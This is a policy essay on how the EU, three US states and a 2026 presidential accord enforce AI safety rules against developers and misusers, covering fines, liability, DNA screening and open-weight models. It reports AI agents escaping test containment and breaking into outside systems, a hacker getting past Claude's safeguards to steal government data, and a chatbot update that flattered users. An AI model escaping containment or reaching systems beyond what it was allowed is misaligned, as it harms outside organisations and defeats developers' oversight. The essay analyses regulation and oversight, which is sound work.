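
An assessor who breaks a chatbot's safeguards in an afternoon can tell the developer, but only an authority with legal powers can make the developer repair them. Suppose that a developer's filter against hacking requests stops working after an update, and the developer keeps selling the model. A complete enforcement system would have seven steps:

1. The developer must publish its safety policy and report serious incidents.
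2. The authority requests documents about the filter.
3. It inspects the company or tests the model itself.
4. It orders the developer to repair the filter.
5. It restricts sales of the model until the filter works.
6. It fines the developer.
7. Someone whom the hackers harmed sues the developer.

The European Union has most of these steps. The American state laws rely on reports and fines, and the accord that President Trump signed with AI companies in September 2026 relies on the companies.

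| Step | European Union | California, New York and Illinois | Accord of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish or report | Reports to the AI Office, few public documents | Public safety framework and incident reports | Reports to the company's own board |
| Request for information | Yes | Mainly the attorney general's general powers | No |
| Inspection or evaluation | Yes, up to the model's weights | Illinois only, by a private auditor from 2028 | By an outside auditor, voluntarily |
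| Order to correct | Yes | No specific power | No |
| Restriction on sale | Yes | No specific power | No |
| Fine | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Up to $1 million for a first violation | No |
| Civil claim by a victim | Under general liability law | Under general liability law | Under general liability law |

### The AI Office's powers

The European Commission, acting through the AI Office, gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after the rules took effect. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that maintains a guide to the Act, developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Until then, criminals may be using older models that the office can do little about.

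The office normally starts by requesting documents. A developer that ignores the request or gives misleading answers risks a fine even if its model is safe. If the documents leave doubts, the office can test the model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the office demand as much access as the developer's own employees have, including to the weights. The office can also make the developer switch off any logs that would record the tests. This is useful because a developer that can watch the tests can patch exactly the requests the testers tried.

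The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to require new safeguards if an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale, withdraw the model or recall it. A developer may offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this with EU competition cases, which companies often settle by promising to change their behaviour.

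The maximum fine, under the European Commission's *Article 101*, is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Fines take time, since the Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine afterwards. According to Christoph, when the Commission enforced the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, it opened a case against X within months, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year.

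A jailbreak can spread online in hours, so the Commission's power to order interim measures probably matters more against misuse than its power to fine. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage. A developer that lost sales because of such an order might well challenge it in court, because the power to act this early comes from the Commission's own implementing rules and not from the Act.

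The office may not have enough people to use all these powers. Agence Europe reports that 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety. Christoph cites the group Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Outsiders can make up for some of the shortage. Companies that build on a model can file complaints, employees can use a secure whistleblowing tool, and a majority of the Act's scientific panel can issue an alert, to which the office must respond within two weeks.

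The AI Act addresses everyday misuse most directly through its ban on systems that make sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material, which has applied since 2 December 2026. The AI Office enforces the Act's bans when the same company provides the system and the underlying model, or when the system is part of a very large platform, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). National authorities, whose resources vary, handle most other systems, including small "nudify" apps built on someone else's model.

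### What signing the Code of Practice changes

A developer that signs the Code of Practice gets no presumption of conformity, but the Commission has promised to focus on whether the developer follows the Code. Developers that have not signed, such as Meta, can expect more frequent and detailed requests for information. The Commission must also consider commitments under the Code when it sets a fine, though Article 101 does not specify whether these commitments should lower it. They probably would if the company had tried to keep them, but a company that signed and then ignored its own framework might deserve a higher fine than one that never signed.

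This arrangement saves the office work because it can check a signatory against a document the signatory wrote. But the signatory also chose its own risk tiers, so the office should examine the tiers before checking whether the signatory follows them.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the office was also asking how developers monitor the use of their models. This question is the most directly relevant to malicious users of any the office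 has asked so far.

In the best-known cases, AI agents accessed outside systems without a criminal directing them or a customer misusing the product. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had left a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations. The inquiries are about how the agents behaved and how well their developers contained them.

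Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the office asked the companies to list every instance in which a model had breached containment, and to say whether this had affected the EU and what they had changed as a result. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January, but a Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

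The companies' best defence may be that the Act exempts research. Article 2(8), which Apollo Research quotes in its work on internal deployment, excludes "any research, testing or development activity regarding AI systems or AI models" before they reach the market or enter service. Both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover them. The exemption makes sense because nobody can learn whether a model can hack a network without letting it try.

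But the exemption covers only what happens before release, so it would be harder to invoke for a model that was already on sale. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* adds that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. This is of limited help to the Commission, because the term refers to planned tests with human participants, which hardly describes an agent escaping from a laboratory. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk.

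That argument seems sound if the developer went on to sell the model, because it then had to take into account what it had learned in the tests. It is much weaker if the model never left the laboratory. The scope of the exemption will also affect protection against misuse, because developers test models with the safeguards removed, and a thief or a dishonest employee would want those versions. If the exemption covers such tests completely, the EU should add a duty to contain the models being tested.

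### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois share "the same core regulatory template", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Each requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to report critical safety incidents.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
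| Published framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

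California can fine a large developer that breaks its own safety framework, which gives the framework nearly the force of law. This is an improvement over a voluntary policy, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague, since a promise to "consider appropriate testing" is much harder to break than a promise to do 200 hours of red-teaming.

New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. But the New York Law Journal (2025) explains that New York's period begins when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, so a company can gain time by investigating slowly. It would be better to start the period when an employee first has good reason to suspect an incident. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, New York allows only 24 hours, according to *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*,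 on Kris Yotam's wiki.

The definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadline. In California, critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, injuries or deaths after someone steals a model's weights or the developer loses control of the model, and certain kinds of deception by a model. A foiled attempt to make a virus would usually not count, although other developers would want to know about it. The theft of 140,000 records from a political campaign platform probably wouldn't count either. The EU's Code of Practice is more demanding. It gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure that involved their model, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten days for a death.

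Of the three states, only Illinois requires an outside audit. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and a summary must appear within 30 days, according to a fact sheet from the technology supplier Carahsoft. However, the auditor checks compliance with the developer's own framework, so an audit doesn't show whether that framework is adequate. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes another useful requirement, that large developers regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally.

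New York has gone furthest in setting up a regulator. Pozza, Scott and White explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the state's new office can write rules. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the financial regulator and pay a share of its costs, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. Because of the fee, the office doesn't have to compete with schools and hospitals for money, and its rulemaking power could let it demand more informative reports without a new law.

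California's SB 53 has been in force the longest, and the Carnegie review by Ziosi and colleagues shows that much of its implementation is still unsettled. Under the law, companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. In the year after it passed, models found and exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. Yet the review concludes that California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and to build up its capacity for evaluating models. According to the review, the state is also still deciding what detail frameworks must contain and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency.

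These gaps are serious because the law's main purpose is to produce evidence. If the reports contain little information, the state learns little about misuse and has few grounds for a fine.

### Federal attempts to block state laws

The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The White House then issued an executive order. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the order aimed to limit such laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. New York enacted its law anyway, and Illinois followed in July 2026. Congress can override a state law and a court can strike it down, but a president cannot repeal it by order.

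Companies reasonably complain about having to follow several laws. When a developer has one model and one security team, filling in three incident forms with two deadlines helps neither the developer nor the public. But the three laws are already very similar, so the extra cost is probably small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. A federal law that kept the strictest version of each duty would remove the duplication without weakening protection. If it instead overrode the state laws and relied on voluntary promises, it would remove the only enforceable duties American developers have to report catastrophic misuse by a deadline.

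### The accord of 29 September 2026

President Trump signed a voluntary accord on 29 September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, the president of OpenAI, and Elon Musk of xAI. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the accord has four steps and describes three: "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor who assesses those controls, and a board committee that evaluates reports from both internal and external auditors. The fourth step may therefore be an internal audit.

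These steps are sensible. Banks and other listed companies have had audit committees for decades. A director who has read that the hacking filter does not work will also find it harder to claim ignorance. The accord leaves open the possibility of making the steps law.

The voluntary accord on AI standards between Trump and AI leaders has no stated means of checking whether the companies comply. Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over it. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, reported at the time that its scope and enforcement remained unclear, and quoted his prediction that the companies would be "policing each other".

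Competitors can do some policing by testing each other's public products. OpenAI could test Claude for jailbreaks, for example, and Anthropic could test ChatGPT. But they cannot see each other's internal controls, which are the subject of the accord, and a company that embarrasses a rival risks retaliation. American consumer law forbids companies to deceive customers, so it can sometimes make a public promise enforceable. That would work for a promise to close abusive accounts within a day, but it is hard to see how a court could decide that a company's controls were not "robust" enough.

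### Comparing fines with the cost of compliance

A developer that cares only about money will compare the cost of complying with the fine it expects for not complying:

expected fine = chance that the authority detects the breach and imposes a fine × size of the fine

For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the largest fine in Europe is 3% of turnover, or €600 million. New York's largest fine for a first violation is $1 million, whatever the company's size. The European maximum is 600 times as large if we treat a dollar as equal to a euro.

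Suppose proper safeguards against hacking would cost the developer €20 million a year, and it has a 10% chance of a fine without them. Both figures are invented. The last column divides the cost of compliance by the fine. If the chance of a fine is higher than the result, compliance is cheaper.

| Fine | Size | Expected fine at a 10% chance | Chance needed to make compliance cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
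| EU maximum | €600 million | €60 million | More than about 3% |
| A tenth of the EU maximum | €60 million | €6 million | More than about 33% |
| New York, first violation | €1 million | €0.1 million | Impossible |

With the maximum European fine, compliance is clearly the better choice. In New York, the developer would save €19 million by breaking the law, even if it were certain to be fined. Fines for later violations are up to $3 million each, so the developer would have to commit eight separate violations in a year before its fines exceeded the cost of the safeguards.

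New York's law originally set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The maximum first fine would still have been less than the €20 million cost of complying in the example, but a second would have brought the total to twice that cost. Governor Kathy Hochul pressed for the reduction, and the New York Law Journal calls the resulting stakes "modest", though for a company of this size even that overstates them.

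The comparison is somewhat unfair to New York, because its law does not require developers to install particular safeguards. The attorney general can seek fines when a developer fails to publish a compliant document, makes a false statement or does not report an incident, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Publishing documents costs much less than €20 million, so a $1 million fine may be enough to get them published, but it is not enough to make a company report an incident that could lose it a large customer.

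The table also exaggerates the threat from Europe. The Commission has not yet fined anyone under these rules, and regulators seldom impose the maximum for a first offence. If the Commission typically imposed a tenth of the maximum, it would have to catch and fine more than a third of offenders for fines alone to deter breaches. Its safety staff is small, so it seems unlikely to catch that share of breaches that leave no visible trace, such as a company cutting a red-team test short.

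Losing sales during a suspension can hurt a developer more than a fine. If the developer's main model brings in €6 billion a year, a one-month suspension costs €500 million in revenue, nearly as much as the maximum European fine. Suspension also stops criminals from using the model through the developer's service, which a fine does not. The Commission should reserve suspension for serious cases, since honest customers lose the model too. But a credible threat of suspension probably does more to get a broken filter repaired within days than the prospect of a fine in three years.

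Reporting an incident can raise a company's chance of being fined, because the report may reveal the breach that caused the incident. This risk discourages companies from reporting. An authority can reduce the problem by lowering fines for companies that report promptly and by fining concealment much more heavily than the original breach.

### Claims by victims

Fines go to the state, but the victims of misuse may want compensation. Suppose a pensioner loses €10,000 to a fake bank message that a chatbot wrote. The fraudster has disappeared, so she sues the chatbot's developer. Under the usual rules of negligence, she has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her loss. The developer will answer that the fraudster chose to commit the crime and could have written the message without AI.

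Courts often hold that another person's crime breaks the link between carelessness and harm, but they are less willing to do so when the crime was foreseeable. If the developer saw only one polite payment reminder, the pensioner will probably lose. She has a much better case if the developer's monitoring flagged an account that had requested 400 versions of the reminder in five languages, and nobody closed it. She would still have to answer the argument that the scam would have happened anyway. This question of uplift is even harder to settle for one message than for a whole population of fraudsters.

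The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Under the directive, a manufacturer cannot reduce its liability for a defect merely because a third party also contributed to the damage. However, the directive covers only injury, damage to property and loss of data, so money a victim transferred to a fraudster is probably not covered.

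Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, told the Associated Press that reducing the risks requires "robust legal liability" along with regulation. One advantage of liability over fines is that it does not depend on an understaffed office noticing the breach, because the victim already knows about the harm and has a reason to sue. The main danger is that developers will look less closely for misuse, because each flagged account they fail to close becomes evidence against them. A court could discourage this by counting a lack of records against the developer.

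Developers would like compliance with a standard to protect them from negligence claims by victims of misuse. Complete protection would be a mistake, because standards go out of date faster than committees revise them. A fairer rule would let a developer use compliance as evidence of reasonable care, and let the victim reply that the developer knew that a required filter no longer worked.

### Small firms and competition

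The usual objection to strict enforcement is that large companies can afford to comply and small ones cannot. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) similarly argues that researchers who publish models with their papers may face duties that they lack the time, budget and expertise to meet. If the Act applies to a model that a doctoral student uploads, it would be odd for it not to apply to an agent that escapes a large developer's control.

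Europe's maximum fine is also larger relative to turnover for small companies. It is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so any company with a turnover below €500 million faces a maximum of €15 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €10 million, that is one and a half times its annual turnover. The Commission must keep its fines proportionate, so it would be unlikely to demand that much, but investors may not want to rely on this.

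Strict enforcement can also delay useful work. A developer that fears a fine may hold back a model that would help hospitals find flaws in their software, or make the model refuse requests from people who defend networks. These losses rarely appear in enforcement reports because nobody can identify the attacks that a better tool would have prevented.

The case against relying on voluntary duties is that competition weakens them. Suppose that repairing a filter would delay a release by a month. If every developer waits, each loses a little revenue, but a developer that waits alone may lose its customers to a rival, so even a manager who wants to wait will be tempted to release. A legal duty that applies to every developer removes much of this pressure, so a responsible company may welcome it.

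The record so far supports this argument, though not conclusively. The Associated Press observes that companies were already doing some of what the September accord asks, or had promised to, as one would expect if companies volunteer mainly when the burden is small. Some developers have built strong safeguards without the threat of a fine. But xAI signed the Code's safety chapter in 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce it, and its Grok 4.5 was still the cheapest model to jailbreak in FAR.AI's 2026 comparison. An attacker can choose the weakest model on the market, so strong safeguards at most developers do not make up for one developer that neglects them.

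The burden on small firms is a reason to limit whom the strictest duties cover, as the state laws already do with their revenue test, but it is a poor reason to keep fines small. New York could make its fines a percentage of revenue, which would cost a small company less than the current $1 million and a large one far more. The Commission could publish what it expects of smaller developers and give them time to correct honest mistakes before it considers a fine. A developer with €20 billion in turnover doesn't need that help, and a fine has little effect on such a company unless the amount exceeds what the safeguards would have cost.

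## Acting against the malicious users themselves

Criminal law binds a fraudster who uses a chatbot, but AI safety standards do not, and fining the chatbot's developer costs the fraudster nothing. Standards can help the police by requiring AI companies to detect such crimes, keep the evidence and pass it on. Governments can also put checks on other things criminals need, such as synthetic DNA or rented computers.

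### From a flagged account to a courtroom

Suppose a developer's monitoring flags the customer who asked for 400 versions of a bank's payment reminder in five languages. The table shows what happens next.

| Step | What a standard should require of the developer | How the fraudster may escape |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Have a person review the flagged account within a day | Runs a model on a private computer, where no company sees the requests |
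| Preservation | Freeze the conversations, payment details and login addresses, with a hash to show that nobody altered them | Stopped using the account long ago, and the developer has deleted the records |
| Closure | Close every account linked to the same card, phone or device | Opens a new account under a false identity |
| Warning others | Send other developers the identifying details in a common format | Moves to a developer outside the arrangement |
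| Report to the police | Report to a named contact once the evidence passes a set threshold | Commits frauds too small for the police to investigate |
| Prosecution | Supply someone who can explain the records in court | Lives abroad, or argues that someone else used the account |

Action against the malicious user failed at several points in a theft of Mexican government data that began in December 2025. According to Tech Brew (2026), Claude at first flagged the requests as malicious, but the hacker eventually got past its safeguards. Anthropic banned the accounts involved. Researchers believe the hacker also turned to ChatGPT, so a ban by one company may have done little to stop the hacker. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) describes an unknown Claude user whose activity lasted about a month. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal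 hundreds of millions of Mexican government* instead reports that a small group breached nine agencies over two and a half months. Both accounts rely on the same security company, Gambit Security.

Developers need a lawful way to warn each other about such users. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. A 2015 US law protected companies from lawsuits when they shared technical signs of hacking, provided they first removed unrelated personal information. But Congress let the law lapse for six weeks in late 2025, and it was never meant for payment scams. The clearinghouse that Executive Order 14409 created deals with software flaws, not suspicious customers, so it does not fill this gap.

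American law on child sexual abuse material offers a useful model for reports to the authorities. An online company that learns of apparent material must report it to a national clearinghouse and preserve the related records for a year, but it does not have to search for the material. The duty works partly because such images are illegal in themselves, unlike a polite payment reminder that a scammer might ask an AI system to write.

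Setting the threshold for other crimes is much harder. OpenAI closed a user's account in June 2025 over violent content but decided the case did not justify telling the police. The user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the following February, and OpenAI then found that the user had opened a second account. A very low threshold, however, would lead developers to report many harmless users. In the earlier example of a chatbot that screens biology questions, about 590 questions remain flagged each day after the second check, and 500 of them are harmless. If the developer reported them all, about 85% of its reports would concern people who meant no harm. A standard should therefore require much stronger evidence, such as a named target or signs that the user has begun to act, for a police report than for a refusal.

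The longest delays occur in cases that cross borders. EU rules that began to apply in August 2026 let prosecutors order evidence directly from certain online service providers in another member state, which must normally respond within ten days. Catching the suspect can still take years. The Justice Department reports that a Romanian man who broke into an Oregon state office's computer in June 2021 was not sentenced until 2026, when he received 56 months. That case did not involve AI, but a prosecutor would face the same delay in one that did. By then, a developer that deleted its logs after a month would have none to give the court.

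### Section 4 of Executive Order 14409

Section 4 of the order directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into or damage computers, or who use it during a break-in to commit another crime. The White House text cites the federal statutes on identity fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud, and all other applicable criminal laws. It expressly covers anyone who uses AI agents to take data unlawfully for a criminal purpose. The law firm Linklaters notes that the order creates no new offences.

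Although the listed statutes include wire fraud, which covers the bank-message scam, section 4 prioritises only cases in which someone illegally accesses or damages a computer. A fraudster who persuades a pensioner to make a transfer usually does neither. Prosecutors can still bring such a case, but the order doesn't make it a priority. The order also doesn't require AI companies to report suspects. Such a requirement might have helped more than telling busy prosecutors what to prioritise.

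Recent cases show that prosecutors can often use existing law, whether AI's role in the crime was large or small. In 2026 a federal jury convicted a Virginia man on charges relating to the deletion of US government databases. The Justice Department said he faced up to 21 years in prison at a sentencing set for 9 September. Prosecutors had alleged that his brother, after deleting databases, asked an AI tool how to clear the server logs. AI played a small part in the alleged crime, but a saved question like his can be valuable evidence of intent.

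In September 2025, Australia's Federal Court ordered a man to pay a civil penalty of A$343,500 for posting deepfake pornography of prominent women. The online safety regulator had sought the penalty. The man had dismissed its removal notice while living abroad, and police arrested him after he travelled to Australia.

Existing law also has gaps. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of possessing obscene AI-generated images of children, because the US Supreme Court has ruled that people have a right to possess obscene material at home. The judge let charges of producing and distributing the images go ahead, and the government appealed the dismissal.

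### The EU ban on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material

The new prohibitions in the European Union's AI Act have applied since 2 December 2026. They bind both the makers and the users of AI tools, with a different test for each.

A maker breaks the ban by offering a tool meant to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate material of identifiable people without their consent. A maker also breaks it by offering a general image generator without adequate safeguards, if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical changes. A user breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of producing such material. According to the European Union's explanation of the amendment, this includes someone who bypasses the safeguards of a lawful tool, but not someone who produces such an image by accident. The maximum fine is €35 million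 or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

It is less clear whether the ban applies to a man who makes a fake nude of a colleague at home. The Act's exemption for personal use seems to leave him to the criminal law. But the European Commission said in its February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices that criminal activity is never purely personal, even if nobody profits from it. On that reading, the ban would apply to him wherever making the image is itself a crime. An EU directive requires member states to criminalise such images by June 2027, but only if the maker then shares them publicly, so the answer could differ between countries if he keeps the image to himself.

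Those guidelines are not binding and were written before the new bans. The Commission is consulting on a supplement until 8 January 2027 and should settle the question there. National authorities need to coordinate with prosecutors before fining an individual, because EU law restricts punishing someone twice for the same conduct.

Britain has also used criminal law against the makers of "nudification" tools. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) advises the police on the new offences.

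On the afternoon the EU ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The tenth, governed by Estonian law, appeared to have gone. The ten sites had received more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, including over six million from the EU. It is too early to judge the ban by its first day, but the result suggests that the threat of a large fine does not deter operators who expect not to be found.

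### App stores, banks and other points of control

If the authorities cannot reach a site's owner, they can still act against the companies the site depends on. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* reports that on the ban's first day, the Commission used its powers under the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they were preventing the spread of these apps. Those powers apply to large platforms whether or not they make AI tools.

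Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) go further in *Targeted and Ignored*, proposing that app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars have a duty to check whom they serve. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members, 46 of them women, whom the sites depicted in deepfake pornography or associated with it. Manipulated images of eight members were live on the sites. Another 22 members appeared on "gateway" pages, which put a link to a nudification tool beside the member's biography or portrait. Removing images would not address these pages, because the visitor has not yet made one. Search engines can hide the pages, and payment companies can refuse to serve the tool's maker, before an image is made.

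These companies may be too cautious. A payment company that fears liability may drop lawful adult sites and artists along with the nudification apps, since it earns little from each. A duty to check should therefore come with a duty to give reasons and hear appeals.

Banks are the equivalent point of control for fraud that uses a fake payment reminder. The fraudster needs an account to receive the money, and the victim's bank can delay an unusual transfer and call the customer. Since October 2024 British banks have had to reimburse most victims of this kind of fraud, up to £85,000, which gives them a strong reason to look for it. They can look for it without knowing whether a chatbot wrote the message.

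### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Someone who learns from an AI model how to make a virus still needs physical DNA, and most laboratories order theirs from specialised companies. Screening those orders can stop an attacker whatever model the attacker used, including one that runs on a private computer. A careful company works through five steps:

1. It checks that the customer and the customer's institution exist and have a plausible need for the order.
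2. Software compares the ordered sequence with the genes of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins.
3. The software also translates the DNA into the protein it would produce and compares that.
4. An expert examines any close match, because harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones.
5. The company asks the customer about the intended use, and then fills the order, refuses it or reports it.

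The translation matters because many DNA sequences produce the same protein. On average, DNA can encode each building block of a protein in about three ways. If each had exactly three, 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, DNA sequences would produce the same protein of 100 building blocks. No list of forbidden sequences could include them all, but they all translate into that one protein.

Screening of DNA orders has weak legal backing. The 2024 US framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen, but it did not bind companies that sold only to privately funded customers. It set the shortest sequence to check at 200 DNA letters, with a drop to 50 scheduled for October 2026. A lower limit makes it harder to hide a gene by ordering it in pieces, but short pieces match harmless organisms more often, which gives experts more matches to review. In May 2025 President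 Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and the office missed the deadline.

The European Commission's draft Biotech Act of December 2025 would make screening mandatory, but it needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states. Britain's screening guidance of October 2024 is voluntary.

Tests have revealed serious weaknesses. In 2024 a team led by Kevin Esvelt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that, with FBI approval, it had sent 38 companies disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 companies shipped them. The shipments were legal, and a single fragment could not infect anyone. But a company cannot know which other fragments its competitors have sold to the same customer, which is a good argument for letting companies compare suspicious orders.

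In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, Microsoft researchers used AI tools to design tens of thousands of variants of 72 dangerous proteins, changing the sequences while trying to preserve the function. Screening programs missed many of the variants. After their makers issued fixes, the programs caught on average about 97% of the variants most likely to work. The researchers did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the missed variants would have been harmful.

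Even imperfect screening can reduce the risk substantially. In the earlier example, an attacker with AI had an overall chance of success of 8 in 10,000. If screening cut the chance of getting the materials from 10% to 2%, the overall chance would fall to 1.6 in 10,000. The attacker might still find a company that does not screen, or make the DNA with a laboratory machine. A standard should cover those machines too, and should require regular disguised test orders, because a company's written screening policy does not show that the screening works.

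### Identity checks by cloud companies

A criminal who wants to run a large model without a developer watching may have to rent computers from a cloud company. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report those who trained large AI models that could help with hacking. The Biden administration left office without finalizing the rule.

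These checks work much better against some threats than others. A cloud company usually cannot see what a customer asks a model, but it can see that someone has rented thousands of chips for a month, which could reveal an attempt to train a powerful model. The checks would miss the bank-message fraudster, who can run a small model on a good laptop. Checking only foreigners also gives them a reason to rent through an American front company, so a standard should require cloud companies to find out who really controls a large account.

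Malicious users can get around these checks with stolen accounts, just as they can get around a chatbot developer's checks. In a lawsuit that became public in January 2025, Microsoft accused a group of using stolen customer credentials to access its AI image service and selling that access to others. Some buyers made sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft later named four defendants, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Cloud companies would be more likely to catch such thefts if a standard required them to investigate sudden changes in how an account is used.

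### Privacy and free expression

People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and political opinions, and may stop if they think a stranger will read the conversation or send it to the police. A novelist who asks how a poisoner would avoid suspicion has reason to worry about monitoring that cannot distinguish fiction from planning. These drawbacks affect every user of a monitored chatbot, but a careful criminal can avoid them by using a private model.

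The European Commission's guidelines allow companies to look for misuse, but not through general monitoring of their users. Companies can respect that limit by having software scan for a short list of serious crimes and letting staff read only what it flags. They should also limit what they share. To recognise a banned fraudster, another developer needs the payment card and phone number, but not six months of conversations. The police should need a court order to get the conversations, unless someone's life is in immediate danger.

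Identity checks also create a store of passport records that a hacker could steal, which adds to the risk for journalists and dissidents who need anonymity. Developers would reduce this risk if they required identification only for the most dangerous functions and had an independent service check passports and tell them only whether each customer passed. Similarly, gene companies can use existing cryptographic methods to compare a DNA order with a list of dangerous sequences without revealing the order to whoever runs the check.

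The deepfake ban also raised free-expression concerns. In April 2026, before the text was final, the rights group AlgorithmWatch (2026) asked legislators to exclude depictions of people who do not exist and to exempt toolmakers that have adequate safeguards. The final law largely does both for intimate images, and also excludes cartoons and physically impossible bodies. These limits make the ban easier to defend than a general ban on sexual images.

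Shared blacklists need the most caution. If one developer wrongly flags a security researcher as a criminal and the others copy the decision, the researcher could lose access to every leading model in a day. A standard should forbid developers from closing an account solely because a competitor did. It should also require them to tell the customer why they closed the account, unless the police ask them to wait, and to assign any appeal to someone who did not make the decision.

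## Dealing with open-weight and foreign models

Most of the safeguards that standards require against misuse run on the developer's own computers. The classifier that screens requests and the monitor that detects 400 versions of a payment reminder work only while customers use the model through the developer's service. A customer can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it without that service. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most capable open-weight models are Chinese. European and American authorities may therefore have little power over their developers.

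### What survives a download

| Safeguard | What happens once anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|
| Screening requests and answers | The user leaves the filter out |
| Identity checks, monitoring and bans | The developer has no accounts to check |
| Withdrawing the model | Existing copies keep working |
| Refusal training | It stays in the model until someone trains it away |
| Filtering the training data | It stays in the model, and undoing it takes much more work |

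*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) uses two OpenAI releases to illustrate the problem of withdrawing a released model. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled its chatbot back to an earlier version after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month.

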